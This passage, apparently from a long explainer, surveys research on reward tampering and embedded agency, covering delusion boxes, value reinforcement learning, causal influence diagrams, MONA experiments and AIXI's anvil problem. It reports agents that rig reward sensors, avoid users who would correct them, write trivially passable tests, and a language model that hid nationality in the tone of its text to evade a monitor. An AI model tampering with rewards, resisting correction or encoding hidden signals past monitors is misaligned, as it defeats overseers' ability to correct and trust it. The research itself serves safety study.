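Each *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as where the dogs have been all afternoon. The formula scores each history and averages the scores, weighted by probability.

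In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment is essentially a switch that is either on or off. A coin toss resets it every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's current position. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace its view of the switch with any picture it chooses. With the box off, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can't see the switch, so it always has to guess and averages 0.5. If the designer had based the score on the picture instead of the switch, the agent would turn the box on, make the picture match its action every time, and average 1.

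The agent leaves the box off because its model includes the box. During a training period, it learns that the box changes the picture but not the switch. It therefore predicts that using the box would make its estimates of the switch less accurate and lower its score.

This reason for keeping a clear view disappears in a fully predictable world. Hibbard points out that once an agent there has learned an accurate model, further observation has no extra value under its utility function. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

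### Finding the designer's target in the model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function cannot refer directly to parts of a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard instead has the designer write a description, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits.

In his other example, the agent observes two variables, each either true or false, and the designer describes the target as the variable that neither observation shows. The observations repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven positions in the cycle. The shortest accurate model therefore contains a third variable, which fits the designer's description.

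For an agent in the physical world, the description might combine text, pictures and recordings. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes designers will have algorithms for this and does not specify them. He accepts that the agent may find no match, in which case it fails or keeps learning, and that the match may change as the model develops.

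A wrong match is more dangerous than no match, because the agent pursues the wrong thing without any sign of trouble. A name and a set of photographs might fit John Smith, his twin brother or an impostor. A more detailed description would exclude some of these, but the designer has to write it without knowing what else the model will contain. The designers may also be unable to check the match afterwards, since Everitt and Hutter note that they may not be able to read the agent's picture of the world if it is stored in a neural network. Hibbard's repair therefore protects the goal from the agent's sensors only if a description written in advance identifies the right thing.

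### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to spare designers from writing the utility function. In their proposal, value reinforcement learning, the agent learns it from rewards. They study the simplest case, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state *s*. A judge, whose utility function the agent does not know, looks at the state and issues an inner reward *ř*. The agent receives

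$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where *d*<sub>*s*</sub> is the self-delusion function, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward in that state. Working sensors pass the reward on unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the judge issued.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts the next state and the reward that the sensors will report there. *C* gives a probability to each candidate utility function. Together they determine the value of an action:

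$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that simply maximises *V* behaves exactly like a reward maximiser, even though *V* averages *u*(*s*), the utility of the state itself. Once the agent has received reward *r* in state *s*, it keeps only the utility functions that assign exactly *r* to *s*. Its expected utility for the state is therefore *r*, even if it produced that reward by rigging the sensors.

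In their chess example, the agent considers two possible utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of a lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the candidate "losing is good" assigns 1 to a lost game, so the agent would conclude from the rigged reward that this candidate is correct. The plan therefore has a value of 1, while a neutral position has a value of 0, so the agent chooses to lose and rig the sensor.

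The repair restricts which actions the agent may consider. An action is "consistency preserving" if, in every state it might lead to and for every possible reward,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability that the sensors will report *r*, and the right side is the agent's current probability that the true utility function assigns *r* to that state. Losing with a rigged sensor fails the test because *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while *C* assigns it only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor passes, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

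For any permitted action, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the objective, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. The agent can still learn about its goal from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk should change your estimate of whether there is any but deciding to look should not.

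They also ran a small simulation in which each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: working, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings all of these actions left the sensor working.

With this test, designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or recognise a rigged sensor inside the agent's model. But the test relies on *B* and *C* agreeing whenever the sensors work. If *B* gives an honest win a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 and *C* gives it 50%, the test rules out the honest win. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving *C* from *B* in a few states where the designers are sure that the sensors work. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had ten candidate utility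 functions. They leave open how much disagreement the method can tolerate, and whether the result extends to agents that act more than once.

The problem can also return if the list of candidates includes the function "a state is as good as the sensors report". Like the proximal model that Cohen and colleagues described, this function fits every reward the agent will ever receive, and it gives the agent a direct incentive to rig the sensors. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its starting probability may be too low to matter. They also describe a way to build candidate functions that depend very little on the state of the sensors, but it assumes that the agent's internal picture of the world is structured similarly to the real world.

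### Drawing what an agent has reason to influence

Diagrams can help designers find incentives to tamper before they build anything. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which a square stands for a decision, a circle for something in the world, and a diamond for what the agent maximises. Arrows show what can affect what.

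A diagram of a cleaning robot might show two paths of arrows from its action to its reward, one through the floor and one through the reward program. The robot can therefore raise its reward by cleaning the floor or by changing the program. If the designers can remove the arrow from the program to the reward, the robot no longer has a reason to change the program.

In general, an agent can have an instrumental goal (an incentive to influence something as a means to reward) only if the thing it would influence lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's decisions to something it maximises. Such a path does not prove that the incentive exists, because the reward might not depend on what the agent does.

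Everitt and colleagues use them to study interference with different parts of the reward process. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes its reward. For instance, some versions of *Super Mario World* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score. An agent tampers with feedback if it interferes with the human corrections that update the program, perhaps by sending itself an update forged to look like the manufacturer's. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward-function tampering because it also changes the program. An agent tampers with the inputs if it feeds the program false information without changing the program itself, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

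### Judging the future by today's reward function

Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The designers want diamonds, so they intend a value of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts with these values reversed. A user stands on one square and corrects both values if the agent passes. Two other squares represent the program's code, and stepping on either one flips the corresponding value between +1 and −1.

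Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The intended result, one diamond under the corrected values, earns 1 per step. Two rocks under the mistaken values earn 2. If the agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything, it earns 3, so a standard agent with enough time rewrites its program.

The main repair, current-reward-function optimisation, changes which version of the program scores the future. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. A standard agent adds up the rewards that the program will pay at each future step, using whatever values the program has by then. The repaired agent at step *k* scores every future state with the values it has now:

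$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the grid at step *t*, and Θ is the pair of values. The agent no longer has an incentive to set both values to +1, because its present values give all three objects a score of 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 2 for the rocks alone.

But its present values are the mistaken ones, so its behavior depends on how it plans for corrections. If it anticipates them, it predicts that after meeting the user it would remove the rocks and bring in the diamond. Its present values score that outcome at −1, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The repair stops it from rewriting the program but gives it a reason to prevent anyone else from rewriting it.

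Alternatively, the agent can plan as if its present values would guide all its later choices. Meeting the user then appears to make no difference, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids a correction. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. It succeeds partly because the user is on its route. If the user had stood out of the way, the agent would have had no reason to make a detour and would have kept collecting rocks.

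Everitt and colleagues also consider agents with an incentive to learn the correct values. A "direct learning" agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot observe, and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that function is. A "counterfactual" agent uses the values the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle similarly predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

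| Agent | Response to the user and the code squares | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipates corrections | Avoids both | Rocks |
| Current function, ignores corrections when planning | Passes the user, leaves the code alone | Diamonds |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Works out what the user would have set | Diamonds |

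The learning agents can plan for several possible goals before the user has settled on one, which may make them more careful about side effects. But a direct learning agent needs its designers to specify how corrections relate to the intended goal. It cannot learn this from experience, because the intended reward never appears in its data. If the designers specify this relationship incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Its incentive to gather information may also be strong enough that it interrogates the user by force. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the harmless policy.

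Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest a combination in which a learning agent plans as if people will never replace its learning process. People could then switch it off and install fixed values without the agent resisting.

All these results assume that the influences left out of the diagrams don't exist. One such assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In practice, an agent might change its reward function to show others that it will cooperate with them, and this change would be worthwhile even by its old values. Designers can check a proposed system for missing arrows like this one, but they can't use the diagram to find an influence that nobody thought to draw.

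### Giving the reward function accurate information

Current-reward-function optimisation does not help if the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false input. In another version of the grid, the program's only input is the image from the agent's camera, which covers four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to the image by visiting a particular square, as if it had taped a small picture to the lens. A standard agent fills all four squares of the image with fake diamonds and then faces the goal area.

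One solution is to give the reward function the full record of actions and observations. It could then give reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step to the right and stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. In practice, though, a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

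Their other solution, which they call belief-based reward, comes from Hibbard. The program scores the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, rather than the camera image. The agent sees the real positions before it can add any fakes, and it can clear the lens later. A model that predicts future images well therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds.

They also find a weakness in this approach. Suppose an agent records 90% confidence that the diamond is in the left square as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, its model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still reads the first number as "left" would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to keep its model from changing, much as the rock collector avoided the user. An agent that ignores such changes when planning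 doesn't have this incentive, but if the program misreads some of its beliefs, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states of belief.

### Limiting how far ahead the agent looks

Tampering often requires preparation that increases reward only later, so another approach is to stop the agent from valuing later rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Badri Vellambi combined this with a physical barrier in a design called Boxed Myopic AI. A human operator and the computer share a sealed room. The agent maximises only the reward the operator gives it during the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. If the agent persuades the operator to leave and do something for it, the results come too late to increase its reward, so it has no reason to seek power outside the room.

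The agent might still adopt a faulty model in which its reward during the episode depends on what its actions cause outside the room, and past data may not rule this out. The prior therefore penalises models that need a lot of memory. Cohen and his co-authors assume that a faulty model that predicts accurately needs more memory than a correct one, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. They then prove that the agent eventually stops using faulty models for good, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty increases. The theorem does not guarantee good behaviour before then. It also assumes that the enclosure holds, so it does not cover an agent that finds a way to send signals through the walls. The agent could also still deceive the operator during the episode.

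Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply short horizons to trained systems, including language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each step, training rewards the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually follow instead of this estimate. A MONA agent can learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the agent's present action to a later reward that it is maximising, but one does lead to the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good.

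### What happened when researchers trained such agents

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed.

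The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but easy to satisfy. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, a program that always prints "true" passes ten correct tests whose answers are all "true". The agent's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. Like the ordinary agent, it came across easy tests during training, but it had no incentive to learn to write them because they earned no extra reward at that step.

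In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan using only its own rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, although its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It conveyed that information through the tone of its rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while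 the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The experiment is good evidence that training on outcomes can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes one. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the ordinary agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

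The researchers also built a version of Armstrong's grid with two blocks. Given accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single block and stopped. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without tampering.

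One of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, an auction, did not produce the problem that MONA is meant to solve. They expected agents with ordinary training to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several forms of collusion, some of them in code, but always went back to bidding competitively. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup and treat the result as inconclusive.

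The result depended heavily on the source of the approval. In one variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary, and the result became the approval, replacing the overseer's prediction of whether the summary would be useful. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the code and correctly predicted a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

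Approval based on foresight avoids this but limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that AlphaGo could have learned such a move under MONA, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. They prove that with perfect approval the method finds the best policy, and that with approval based on an expert's prospects it does at least as well as the expert. But both proofs define success in terms of the specified reward, so they do not help if that reward is wrong.

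MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps short enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how short that is for a very capable system. A short horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids longer schemes either, since it may happen to take the first action of one if that action also earns immediate reward. In 2025 the researchers advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time, and to study MONA for later ones.

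All these repairs rely less on the reward signal and more on something else. Hibbard's proposal relies on a description written in advance, value reinforcement learning on two sets of beliefs that match, current-reward-function optimisation on a complete list of causal routes, and the short-horizon designs on a sealed room or an overseer's foresight. This can be an improvement, since people can examine the room or a single proposed step before the agent acts. It helps less when the new requirement concerns the inside of a model that the agent has yet to learn. Everitt and colleagues add that designers must still choose a good reward function after removing the incentive to tamper.

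## What goes wrong when a planner assumes it is outside its world

AIXI chooses its actions as if it were outside the world they affect. Changing what the agent maximises does not remove this assumption, and most of the repaired agents built on the same mathematics share it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state the assumption exactly: the agent's policy is fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. They compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

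At every step *t*, the model works like this:

$$a_t = \pi(h_{t-1}), \qquad e_t \sim \nu(\,\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here π is the policy, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the history so far, and ν is the environment, which draws the next percept at random. The policy appears only on the left and the environment only on the right. The environment can therefore influence the agent's next choice only by sending a percept, and it can respond to the agent's action but not to how the agent computed it.

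*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) calls this kind of agent Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. A real computer and its surroundings can affect each other across the Cartesian boundary without using the computer's input and output channels. Heat can flip bits in its memory without passing through its camera, and other machines can read its code or measure its temperature before it has done anything.

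### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers run a good approximation of AIXI on a computer in a metal box. They give it a camera, a robot arm and a lever that drops an anvil on the box. The programs that still fit its history make different predictions about what will happen if the system pulls the lever.

| What happens after the anvil falls | Can AIXI consider it? |
|---|---|
| Images and rewards continue as before | Yes |
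| The reward is 1 forever | Yes |
| The image is black and the reward is 0, whatever the agent does | Yes |
| The world ignores the agent's actions and obeys another program instead | Yes |
| The percepts stop | Yes, as missing probability |
| The computation that chooses the actions stops or changes | No |

AIXI cannot represent the last possibility, even as an unlikely one. Its hypotheses do not include the policy, so none of them can describe the policy breaking, and no evidence can add one that does.

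Whether the agent pulls the lever depends on the hypotheses it does have. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle and expects that to continue if it leaves the lever alone. It believes that crushing the box will cut its reward to 0 forever with probability *p*, raise it to 1 forever with probability *q*, and otherwise change nothing. Pulling the lever then gains 0.5 per cycle with probability *q* and loses 0.5 per cycle with probability *p*, so the agent pulls it if *q* is larger than *p*.

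Nothing the agent observes before the blow tests these predictions directly. Suppose the program that predicts a reward of 0 takes 43 bits and the one that predicts a reward of 1 takes 40. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight, and if both have predicted every percept correctly, that ratio is the same after a million cycles. The blow would show which prediction is right, but it destroys the computer that would have learned from the result.

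The agent might learn that being crushed would stop it from working by watching other computers get crushed. One of Bensinger's commenters argued that a program in which every crushed computer stops working should be shorter than one that makes an exception for the agent's own computer. Another replied that every hypothesis to which AIXI gives significant weight must already single out that computer, because the actions come from it. The reply is correct, but singling out the computer does not make it indestructible, and a program may need extra bits to specify that it survives an anvil. Nobody can calculate the program lengths that would settle this.

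### What AIXI cannot represent, and what it may do

Critics often combine the claims that AIXI cannot represent its own computation, that it cannot represent its own end, and that it will destroy itself.

AIXI cannot represent its own computation, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most time *t* per cycle. It runs so many of these programs that it takes longer than *t* per cycle itself, so it cannot be one of them. Other agents cause the same problem. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an AIXI that shares its world with another AIXI faces an environment outside its class of hypotheses.

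AIXI can still learn a lot about the box. Bensinger accepts that some of AIXI's hypotheses describe the circuits accurately, or even contain simulated scientists who understand them. But AIXI cannot represent the fact that these circuits do its own reasoning.

One commenter thought this might not matter much, because AIXI could notice a large computer whose outputs always match its own actions, make a trivial change to it, and see that its arm follows the computer. Bensinger found this plausible, but expected AIXI to treat the computer as a tool and experiment on it more freely than on something it took to be itself. The commenter answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its rewards if the computer broke. That gives AIXI a good reason to avoid anvils, but Bensinger's worry is stronger for kinds of damage it has never tried, such as a fault that changes its goal but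 leaves the arm working.

AIXI can mostly represent its own end, because its hypotheses include programs that stop sending percepts. Bensinger objects that such a program describes the end of everything, not a world that carries on without the agent. The difference matters if we want the agent to care about what happens after it is gone, but not if the agent only maximises its own reward.

Nobody has proved that AIXI will destroy itself. Yudkowsky wrote only that it "may" drop an anvil on its head. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove the failures that people attribute to AIXI, but their theorems concern how well a variant of it predicts. Some critics of the anvil argument argue that any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake, whether or not it can represent itself, because an agent with a self-model but no experience still wouldn't know that anvils are heavy.

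### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a definition of death already present in AIXI's mathematics. Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another, and AIXI cannot screen them all out in advance. As a result, the probabilities it gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. A weighting with this property is a semimeasure, and the semimeasure loss is the missing amount:

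$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

If the probabilities of the possible next percepts after action *a* sum to 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as a 10% chance of death. The policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again.

A reward maximiser provably treats this missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0, so it can take death into account without an explicit concept of death.

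The result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. Hutter's one-line formula counts only programs that print percepts through the last cycle, *m*. A program that stops printing percepts in cycle 10 adds nothing to any action's score, even if it predicts rewards for the first nine cycles. Martin and colleagues use a version that adds up expected rewards cycle by cycle, so if the agent dies in cycle 10, the rewards from the first nine still count.

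### Why subtracting 1 from every reward can make an agent suicidal

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every policy's total falls equally. But an agent that may die early collects fewer rewards on average, so its total falls by less.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of this effect. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one-half, the second one-quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. If a designer subtracts *c* from every reward, these values become 1 − *c* and (2 − *c*)/3.

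| Amount subtracted | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Risky |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Risky |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.00 | Risky |

Death is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever, so it is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the range −1 to 0, and death becomes the best outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and another action has positive value. They also prove that it chooses certain death whenever it can if rewards are always negative. The agent may still risk death when rewards are positive. Subtracting 0.6 from the rewards in the example leaves both positive, but the agent prefers the action that has an even chance of killing it.

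Designers could avoid this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues instead suggest exploiting the effect by giving the agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was capable enough, perhaps before it could become dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

Their suggestion also requires the agent to predict that destroying its computer would end its percepts, which the mathematics does not guarantee. If the agent instead expects a crushed computer to bring black images and a reward of −1 forever, it would protect the computer even though its rewards are negative.

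### Surviving makes the agent overconfident

An agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk. Hypothesis R includes this risk, and hypothesis S predicts the same percepts without it. Each time the agent survives, R's weight relative to S falls by a tenth. If they start equal, S is about a hundred times as likely as R after 44 cycles. Only about one agent in a hundred survives that long, and every survivor concludes that it is almost certainly safe, even though it still has a 10% chance of dying in the next cycle.

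Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI. As long as AIXI survives, its estimated risk of death from the actions it takes shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. Only dying could correct the estimate, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. In another example, one action is always safe and the other sends the agent over a cliff. AIXI avoids the cliff, so it never gets evidence that it would survive the fall. It becomes overconfident only about risks that it takes and survives. An agent that drops small weights on its computer without damaging it may therefore become more willing to try heavier ones.

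### Missing probability as ignorance

In their paper on value, Wyeth and Hutter offer another interpretation of the missing probability. A program that stops producing output may have failed as a predictor, which doesn't mean the agent is about to die. They write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

One proposal is to treat missing probability as ignorance. Suppose AIXI gives a 50% chance to a reward of 1 and a 30% chance to a reward of 0.5, leaving 20% unassigned. That 20% could belong to any possible reward, so the agent considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each outcome at least its stated chance, a collection called a credal set. A Choquet integral gives the agent's expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

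| Treatment of the missing 20% | Expected reward, scale from 0 to 1 | After subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with a value of 0 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst reward | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Ignore it and scale up the other chances | 0.81 | −0.19 |

When the lowest reward is 0, assuming the worst gives the same value as assuming death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this also holds over a whole lifetime if the rewards are non-negative and include 0. After the subtraction, the two assumptions give different values. If the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance, the subtraction lowers its expected reward by exactly 1, as an ordinary change of scale should, so the subtraction cannot make the agent suicidal. If the agent treats the missing probability as death, its expected reward falls by only 0.8.

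But ignorance can make an agent reckless if the missing probability represents death. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the pessimistic agent assumes it will receive at least 1 per cycle after the interaction ends. This raises the value of always taking the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3, which is higher than the safe policy's value of 1.

Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They consider scaling up the remaining probabilities as an alternative, but this ignores the silent programs, including any that correctly predict the agent's end.

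### The Precommitment Game

The anvil crosses the boundary between the agent and its world by changing the agent's computation. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), designed a game in which another robot crosses that boundary by reading the agent's code.

The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry their programs in memory registers that other robots can inspect. It has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and has shields that Rob cannot break in time. The player's score is the total value of what the robots in the left cell hold at the end.

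Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can verify in advance that Rob will keep the bargain. It cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads Rob's first eight registers. They must contain a short program in a set form, which waits, drops Rob's cargo on the next turn, and then waits again. Omega doesn't care what the other registers contain. To win, Rob has to do the following:

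1. Move to the right cell.
2. Put the required program in its first eight registers and let Omega inspect them.
3. Drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Load a new program and pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A simple program written for this game does all five steps, but AIXItl cannot, however large it is and however many times it plays. It can only read percepts from an input register and write commands to an output register, so it can choose to drop the cargo but can't replace the code in its program register with the short program that Omega requires. Soares concludes that AIXItl is not the best possible agent of its size once it is part of the world. Even the uncomputable AIXI would lose if it ran inside an uncomputable version of Botworld.

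Soares considered the objection that anyone can invent a game to defeat a particular agent. He replied that this game does not target AIXItl, since Omega would accept any robot with the right code in its registers. He agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a winning program for Rob, but AIXItl fails only when it runs on Rob itself.

Soares noted that connecting AIXItl's output to its own code might remove the limitation, but that the result would no longer be AIXItl. One reader expected such an agent to perform very badly, because it would probably overwrite itself with something useless before learning the rules. The reader also pointed out that the winning program had a different advantage because its author already knew how the game worked.

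Another reader proposed a safer connection. Rob would save a backup of AIXItl, run the program AIXItl had chosen, and then restore the backup. Rob would accept only programs that are certain to finish and cannot touch the backup. AIXItl could then choose the program that Omega wants to see and be restored after the trade. This is a good answer to the claim that no machine running AIXItl can win. But the engineer has to recognise that the code matters and make choosing it one of AIXItl's available actions. The reader also accepted that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and that something might damage the backup.

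Engineers may overlook other ways the computation affects the world. In an example from Soares, Rob and Omega each get 2 points if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes so much computation that Rob heats up. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if it rises, which leaves each with 1 point. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs on every turn and cannot choose to stop, so it gets 1 point even if it plans to cooperate. The backup would not help here unless the engineers also gave AIXItl a way to pause its calculations.

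### Pain and guided experience

In a comment on Bensinger's post, Cole Wyeth reported that Hutter did not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent can watch its own arm through its camera and learn how its body behaves, even if it never models the computation that chooses its actions. People also begin life without understanding that their thoughts depend on their brains, and most still avoid fatal head injuries.

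Engineers can help by giving the agent a form of pain, lowering its reward whenever something strikes or overheats the box. After many small knocks, the simplest rule that fits the agent's experience may be that harder blows lower the reward more. The agent can then avoid the anvil without knowing what is inside the box. Pain also protects people, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves severely.

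Bensinger replied that an agent protected this way would depend on constant supervision and punishment. Pain would deter the agent only from dangers that the engineers anticipated, or from similar ones. Deleting a file that the agent needs might not hurt at all. He also distinguished a newborn that drops an anvil on its head because it lacks data from AIXI, whose faulty prior includes assumptions about itself that no amount of data can change.

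Another of Bensinger's commenters described an agent that could learn about its own destruction in stages. It runs on synchronised computers in several cities, each with its own camera and arm. When somebody destroys a computer, that city's image goes black and its arm stops responding. The agent could reasonably expect that destroying all the computers would leave it with no images and no working arms. If its rewards also fall each time it loses a computer, it has a reason to protect the last one.

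Wyeth later worked out how non-destructive brain surgery might teach the same lesson to an agent with a single computer. Suppose the engineers alter the circuits so that the arm moves right when AIXI chooses left. What AIXI learns depends on how it remembers its past actions. If its history records "right", it treats the move as a mistake somebody else made while controlling the arm, and learns nothing about the danger of surgery.

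Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what AIXI would have chosen, given the percepts so far. The agent works out that it chose left, sees in the camera image that the arm went right, and has to explain the difference. If such mismatches happen only during surgery, a short explanation is that changes to the circuits change what the arm does. A falling anvil would change the circuits permanently, so the agent would expect to lose control and perhaps never receive reward again.

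He proves that interference with this agent has the same effect on expected reward as building the interference into ordinary AIXI's world:

$$V^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

The recalculating agent (left) acts in environment μ while interference *f* alters its actions. Ordinary AIXI (right) acts without interference in an environment μ<sub>*f*</sub> that makes the same alterations. Their expected rewards are equal, so the recalculating agent can treat damage to its brain as another fact about the world. Wyeth takes this to mean that the agent deals optimally with any interference a program can describe. But it is optimal only in the sense that AIXI is, which does not guarantee the best result in a particular world.

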